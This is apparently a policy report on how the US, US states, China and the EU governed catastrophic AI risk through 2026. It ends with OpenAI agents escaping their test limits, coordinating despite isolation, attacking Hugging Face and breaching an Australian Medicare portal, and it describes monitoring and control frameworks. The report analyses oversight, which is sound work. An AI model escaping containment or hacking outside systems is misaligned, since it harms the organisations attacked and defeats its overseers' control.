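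The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Nobody could measure those properties in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce wrote a better criterion. The requirement covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

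Companies had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and size. But the order set no standard for passing the tests and gave nobody the power to stop a release, so if a company had released a model despite alarming results, the Commerce Department would have needed some other law to intervene.

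The duty was binding because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence and sets penalties for refusing. Critics, many of them Republicans, thought this stretched a law about wartime supply to cover the supervision of private research. The administration reasonably replied that the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey industries important to defence. The more practical weakness was that Biden had imposed the duty by signature alone, so another president could end it the same way. Commerce proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

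### Who shaped the order

The clearest outside influence was RAND. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND's staff had helped draft the order, particularly the reporting requirements for the most powerful systems. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Politico also noted that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Some critics considered this undue influence by wealthy donors, though administrations often ask think tanks for text. RAND's reported role is much better evidence of influence than a coincidence of dates, and it fits Kingdon's view that officials use the proposals that specialists have ready.

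The companies had some influence too. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. The order made part of that promise compulsory. It left out the licensing agency that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed to senators in May.

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led much of the work, and Ben Buchanan advised on AI. The best-known story about the order comes from Reed, who told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Reed said that if the president hadn't already been worried, the film, in which a rogue AI threatens the world, gave him plenty more to worry about. He also recalled that Biden was alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that clones a voice from a few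 seconds of speech.

These stories explain very little about the order, though they may well be true. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order. Alarm at a film can make a president impatient for action, but it doesn't explain a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. It is also hard to tell how much the May 2023 extinction statement contributed, because the officials and think-tank staff who cared most about catastrophic risk had been worried about it for years.

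### What fell away in January 2025

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, it required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

The reporting duty ended at once, and Commerce never issued its permanent rule. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could restore the duty as quickly as Trump removed it. Some of Biden's other measures lasted longer. His October 2024 national security memorandum on AI remained in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with one that instructs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

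The federal testing centre also survived. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced it as the US AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so the revocation did not cancel them.

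In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But he kept its testing for national security risks and wanted it to cover foreign models too. The centre's mandate was probably useful to both administrations because it was narrow and technical. The centre still can't compel a company to submit a model. Commerce created it without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could close it or change its purpose again.

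### From Paris to the cyber order

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted to talk about opportunity, and warned European governments not to regulate American companies heavily.

Trump published his AI Action Plan that July. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order accurately but incompletely summarises the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations. The plan also directed the Commerce centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, supported screening of DNA orders, and called for federal guidance on responding to AI incidents. So federal officials kept working on several of the dangers Biden had named, but companies no longer had to report to them. The plan doesn't bind developers, and the next president can discard it.

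In the defence act for 2026, Congress required the secretary of defence to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April of that year, with the deputy secretary and the armed forces' second-ranking officers among its members (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* has the text). Because the law requires the committee, a president can't abolish it by executive order, but it has no authority over AI companies.

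In his December 2025 order on a national policy framework, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The administration published its legislative framework in March 2026. Another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the framework's themes as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not catastrophic risk.

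Within three months the administration had a new AI security policy, largely because of what the models could do. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had released systems that could find software weaknesses on a large scale, and that officials feared criminals or hostile states would use them against banks, hospitals and power networks. On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it he still refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but accepts that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

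The order created a voluntary framework for examining new models early. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. Developers in the scheme can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify, which makes them less likely to break their promise by accident. Outsiders can't examine the test this intelligence agency uses, but publishing a list of the most dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test.

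Politico had published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical. One important change was that the signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, while an earlier draft had allowed up to 90, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Thirty days may be enough to warn banks and patch the worst flaws, but is probably too short for the slower trials that measure whether a model helps novices with biology.

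In July the White House added a group through which AI developers and essential services share the vulnerabilities they find. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the group included makers of open-source models.

In this case, the models' capabilities seem to have influenced the Trump administration more than any public letter did. The administration had heard warnings about extinction for more than a year and dismissed them, but it acted within months on models that could hack into a bank. This threat was also easier to fit into existing policy, since agencies already defended networks and knew whom to contact. The order binds only the agencies it addresses, and Trump or a successor can revoke it.

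### The accord of September 2026

By September AI agents had escaped their test environments, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI, with executives of six companies. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

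Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the faults it finds get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator independently examines the same controls. An independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports on it.

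On paper, the accord asks for more than Biden's order, which didn't require an outside auditor or involve a company's directors. But the order required companies to send their test results to the government, while the accord relies mainly on the company's board. The signatories also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit without anyone being able to compare the results. They promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which would help if they do it.

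The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so a false public claim to have complied might carry some legal risk, but this does not oblige companies to keep a model under control. The accord leaves room for later regulation. Without it, compliance depends on the companies and on whether this president or the next one reminds them of their promises.

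The administration has set some deadlines. On 3 December officials met the signatories, who agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The signatories also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

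Public worry probably helped bring the accord about. An Associated Press report carried by NPR described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, and mentioned local opposition to data centres. But Trump had set out his preferred remedy before the meeting, writing that he would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and would use existing civil and criminal law to look for "BAD". The incidents and warnings may therefore explain why he acted that month, though he would likely have wanted any accord to be voluntary even without them.

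### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the members. Its two outside advisers are David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

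The force's charter directs its members to find ways for government and business to prepare for and respond to AI threats, and to report on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained, adds that the work also covers finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. The members' powers are much narrower than this remit. They can recommend better use of the authority agencies already have, and officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risk.

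The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter, which set a 120-day deadline. Counted from that day, the deadline is 12 February 2027, though Wiles can extend the work or hand it to another agency. The leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to the White House, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

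The leaders then divided the work. Michael heads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate group on carrying out the accord. Sacks leads a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Model control had no comparable place in the administration's legislative framework seven months earlier.

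Michael's task is the closest to Biden's old reporting duty. He is to develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". His version could be more useful in an emergency, when an early alert about an escaped agent matters more than a quarterly report on training plans. But it depends on the company noticing the problem and choosing to report it. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so Clayton can't punish a company for not reporting. He told CNBC that enforcement would go through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department, and those agencies would need to show that a company had broken an existing law.

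Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including whether he would set safety standards or review models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). The charter and the first meeting have partly clarified this. Clayton coordinates people who have legal powers, which is useful, particularly with Ferguson as a vice-chair. But he has no new power to review a model or delay its release, and the next president does not have to keep his post.

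The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, coordinates investigations that involve AI, and advises on legislation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It has also absorbed the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which the attorney general announced in January after Trump's order to challenge state laws. The same unit may therefore help enforce federal AI policy and sue states over their own AI policies.

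### What the states put into law

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo yearly audits. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so the link between a public warning and a proposed law was unusually direct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost while smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

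The experts recommended openness and independent checks. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold Biden had used, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow their methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

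California's SB 53 is binding, and a new president can't revoke it. But like Biden's order, it mostly makes companies disclose what they do. A developer can comply by writing a modest safety plan and following it, and state officials can't use the law to block a model before release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to the California law before she signed it that December. The signed law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January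 2027.

Illinois chose to legislate on audits. Disclosure laws give regulators a company's own account of its safety work, but regulators can't easily tell whether that account is true. Audits address this weakness. The six signatories of the White House accord have also promised outside audits, but a state can enforce a statute even when a company no longer wants to keep its promise.

The laws of a few states can affect the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for everyone else. Critics mainly object to this national reach. Companies may face several sets of deadlines and definitions, and critics reasonably ask why California or New York should settle a question of national security. Supporters of the state laws usually answer that Congress has had years to settle it. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year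 ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but they did not replace the states' laws with federal rules.

Trump's December 2025 order can't cancel a state law by itself. He needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Congress will be less willing to help him from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, and expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

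## How China and the European Union put AI risk into standing plans and law

Britain and the United States mostly responded to AI risk with new bodies, executive orders and promises from developers. China added AI to an emergency system built for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. The European Union added the largest models to a product safety law it was already negotiating. A new government would find either arrangement harder to drop than an executive order, but by late 2026 neither had been tested in a severe AI emergency.

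### AI in China's emergency plan

In February 2025, China's government issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan that lists "artificial intelligence security", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. Other evidence from those months supports this reading. At a session on 28 February, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, placed AI risks under "public security" with disaster prevention and food safety, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. In April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

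Under the plan, officials should watch for AI hazards, but the definition of a sudden incident in Chinascope's summary doesn't name AI. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and financial crises. In an emergency, officials would presumably treat an AI hazard as whichever of these it most resembled.

The plan is based on China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A separate guide by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out the detailed procedure for AI. The committee drafted it in December 2024 and adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The voluntary guide applies the four phases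 to companies that offer generative AI services.

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and four levels of severity. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the level depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on the size of business losses. Those criteria suit a data breach, but an AI agent that had quietly copied itself onto other computers might rank low at first because it had not yet damaged anything.

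The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and urges Australia to follow, but it also argues that cyber incident plans fit AI emergencies badly. For example, a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon has not breached anyone's data or computers. The Chinese guide seems open to the same objection, because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and took the guide's ten categories from an existing national standard.

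### How much of the Chinese plan works

Prevention has the firmest legal basis in China, but the rules mostly address dangers other than catastrophic risk. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. They must show, for example, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and doesn't discriminate. Zhang and colleagues found that measures against catastrophic risk during research and development were underdeveloped. They recommended that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities and make developers decide in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards.

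Some Chinese developers had promised part of this voluntarily. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory later proposed "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

In early 2026, China's ability to warn of AI risks and respond to them was tested on a small scale when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut down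 any that behaved abnormally. Officials acted quickly, but telling offices not to install a program is much easier than stopping an agent that has already escaped.

For recovery, the guide asks companies to assess their own response after an emergency. Zhang and colleagues propose adding blameless investigations and regular exercises that simulate past incidents and near misses.

China added more specific rules on agents in 2026. A May policy from three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials also began drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. In September the standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework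 3.0* (2026), with an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework's preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

A written plan is good evidence that a government takes a risk seriously, but weak evidence that it could contain an incident. In the same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created swiftly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). This suggests he didn't think China already had one. According to The Strategist, a usable plan also needs agreed steps for making decisions, clarity about who can authorise what, and contacts with developers and data centres established before a crisis. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this Chinese officials have settled.

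It is also unclear how well China can test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But *AI Safety in China #19* found its domestic mandate, relationship with the government and testing ability unclear.

Chinese developers prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes response even harder, because a government can order a company to switch off its own service but can't recall copies already on other people's computers.

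### Warnings in China

Chinese experts issued a public warning three months before TC260's draft emergency guide. In September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the technology executive Zhang Hongjiang and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling for institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so he could advise officials privately. Officials had many chances to hear the argument, including at the Bletchley summit, which China attended in 2023.

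China reacted more coldly to American warnings. In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives called for slower development, China Daily described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The next day Guo said countries should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and pointed to the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

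The framework came out two days after Amodei's essay, but the committee can't have written it in response. It runs to more than 100 pages in two languages, and TC260 had published the earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025. Actual incidents more clearly influenced what officials said. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator cited frontier models that had escaped their test environments and entered outside systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

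### How the largest models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI according to how it was used, with strict duties for tasks such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. A general-purpose model didn't fit this scheme, because its developer can't know everything customers will do with it. National governments noticed the gap early. They included general-purpose systems in the negotiating position they adopted on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, but left most of the detail for later.

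The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for specific duties on the developers of "foundation models". In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and didn't want to burden them. In December, the negotiators agreed on a compromise that gave developers of all general-purpose models fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, and added heavier ones only for models with "systemic risk".

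They then needed a way to tell which models had systemic risk. Like Biden's order, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in, and presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training. For a typical language model, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with 400 billion such values and 15 trillion tokens would need about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and would therefore exceed the threshold.

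The European Commission explained that its computing-power threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Biden's threshold was ten times higher and would have covered neither. The European threshold also excluded most European models, which probably made the compromise easier for Paris and Berlin. Its main weakness is that it becomes outdated, since ordinary models eventually cross any fixed threshold and better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

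EU politicians responded publicly to the open warnings of 2023. In April, the European Parliament's lead negotiators and several colleagues answered the pause letter with one of their own. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist claims and promised rules for very powerful AI. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament.

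Even so, governments had already adopted the idea before the warnings came. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had itself been lobbying since 2021 for general-purpose systems to be included. In June 2023, more than 150 European executives warned in their own open letter that Parliament's rules would harm the continent's competitiveness. It seems plausible that the alarm about AI risk helped Parliament hold out for binding duties in November, but ChatGPT's popularity could have had the same effect.

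### What developers must do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before release. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft or attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that stays out has to prove by other means that it meets the same legal duties. Signatories must plan for loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that current models haven't reached.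 They must also estimate when their models might pass the highest level, which gives officials some time to prepare.

The code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. Zhang and colleagues note that a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which is sensible because officials depend on companies to come forward.

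### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had just postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement and can demand documents, then access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation. If it finds a serious problem, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

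Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He puts the maximum for withholding information at 1%, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts it at 3%, and the text of Article 101 supports the higher figure.

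The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But Christoph had suggested in May that the office start with routine requests, and the office might well have sent some in August without the incidents.

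Officials became blunter as the reports accumulated. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. According to *KI-Angriffe* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026), she thought the industry's talk of human extinction might be marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

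On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time clearly because of the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before the public heard of them. But Virkkunen said that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

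The Act may not cover incidents in which a model escapes during testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question, and lawyers dispute the answer, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's case is probably stronger when the escaped agent runs on a model the company already sells in Europe, because the duty to manage systemic risk continues after release.

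Staffing is another limit. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the largest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which also has a secure channel for whistleblowers. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, as several civil society groups complained in an open letter that Uuk describes.

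### How the two systems compare

The European law took more than five years from proposal to enforcement, while China finished its emergency guide nine months after the first draft and had a policy on agents eight months later. China moved faster partly because it wrote guidance rather than binding rules. Its binding rules for public AI services deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and its standard on agents was still a draft in September. The European duties on catastrophic risk are law, and violations can bring large fines, though the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under them by late November.

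China checks more models before release, because a public chatbot can't launch there without passing an assessment, while a European release needs no official approval. But the EU's AI Office can demand much deeper access to models, including for the dangers that matter most to this report. Both systems are weakest on models that developers use only internally. China's assessment covers services for the public, and the European exemption for testing may apply until the model goes on sale. During internal use, an agent may have the fewest safeguards and the most access to the company's computers.

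European arrangements are also easier for outsiders to check. The duties and penalties are public, and commissioners answer reporters' questions about them, though the Commission has not released the companies' replies. China publishes its frameworks in Chinese and English but discloses much less about how they work in practice. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves but not published the results. In Europe, journalists told the Commission about incidents that companies had not reported. Chinese officials are less likely to get such help, because the state controls much of the press.

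## What governments do in an AI emergency, and what the 2026 incidents showed

The two best-documented control incidents of 2026 began inside OpenAI, while the company was training and testing agents. Neither was a catastrophe, but the people involved had to do most of what a serious emergency would require: notice that something was wrong, tell the developer and the government, decide what to do, stop the systems and inform the public.

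### The two incidents

OpenAI later reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and went beyond its limits. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

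The Medicare breach happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

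### Who noticed

Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview AI company staff about once a month, because employees are often among the first to see trouble. They also found that Biden's reporting rules, then in force, required companies to report the results of formal safety tests but not alarming things their staff noticed at other times. A year later, Somani and colleagues found that detection still relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommended standard tests and better tracking of computing resources.

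Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review billions of past agent runs. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't written to the agency concerned, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Monthly interviews with OpenAI's researchers would not have revealed the breach in June, because the researchers didn't know about it.

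Automatic monitoring looks more promising for this kind of incident. Kwon said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they interact with the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Searching old records takes much more work. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide by early October. Few governments could do that work themselves, even if a company gave them the records.

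### How the news reached the government

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2.42am on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It used an address where members of the public report security flaws. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical people. Marles had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but nobody had formally told the government by then, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

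OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a clear legal duty to report either incident promptly. Australia had no reporting rule specific to AI. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In the United States, Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither.

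Somani and colleagues had recommended that developers write clear procedures for escalating an incident and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, counted from the day it recorded the breach, the government would have received the Medicare notice by 15 August, nearly four weeks sooner but still eight weeks after the event. The deadline would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach.

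The email then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces its path using almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament in November. Services Australia's security staff first saw it during a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The minister's advisers received a briefing on Thursday, and the prime minister's office heard on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

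That Saturday, someone from the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute. It hadn't. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said his team had first focused on verifying and fixing the problem "from a cyber incident perspective". The person from the minister's office suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

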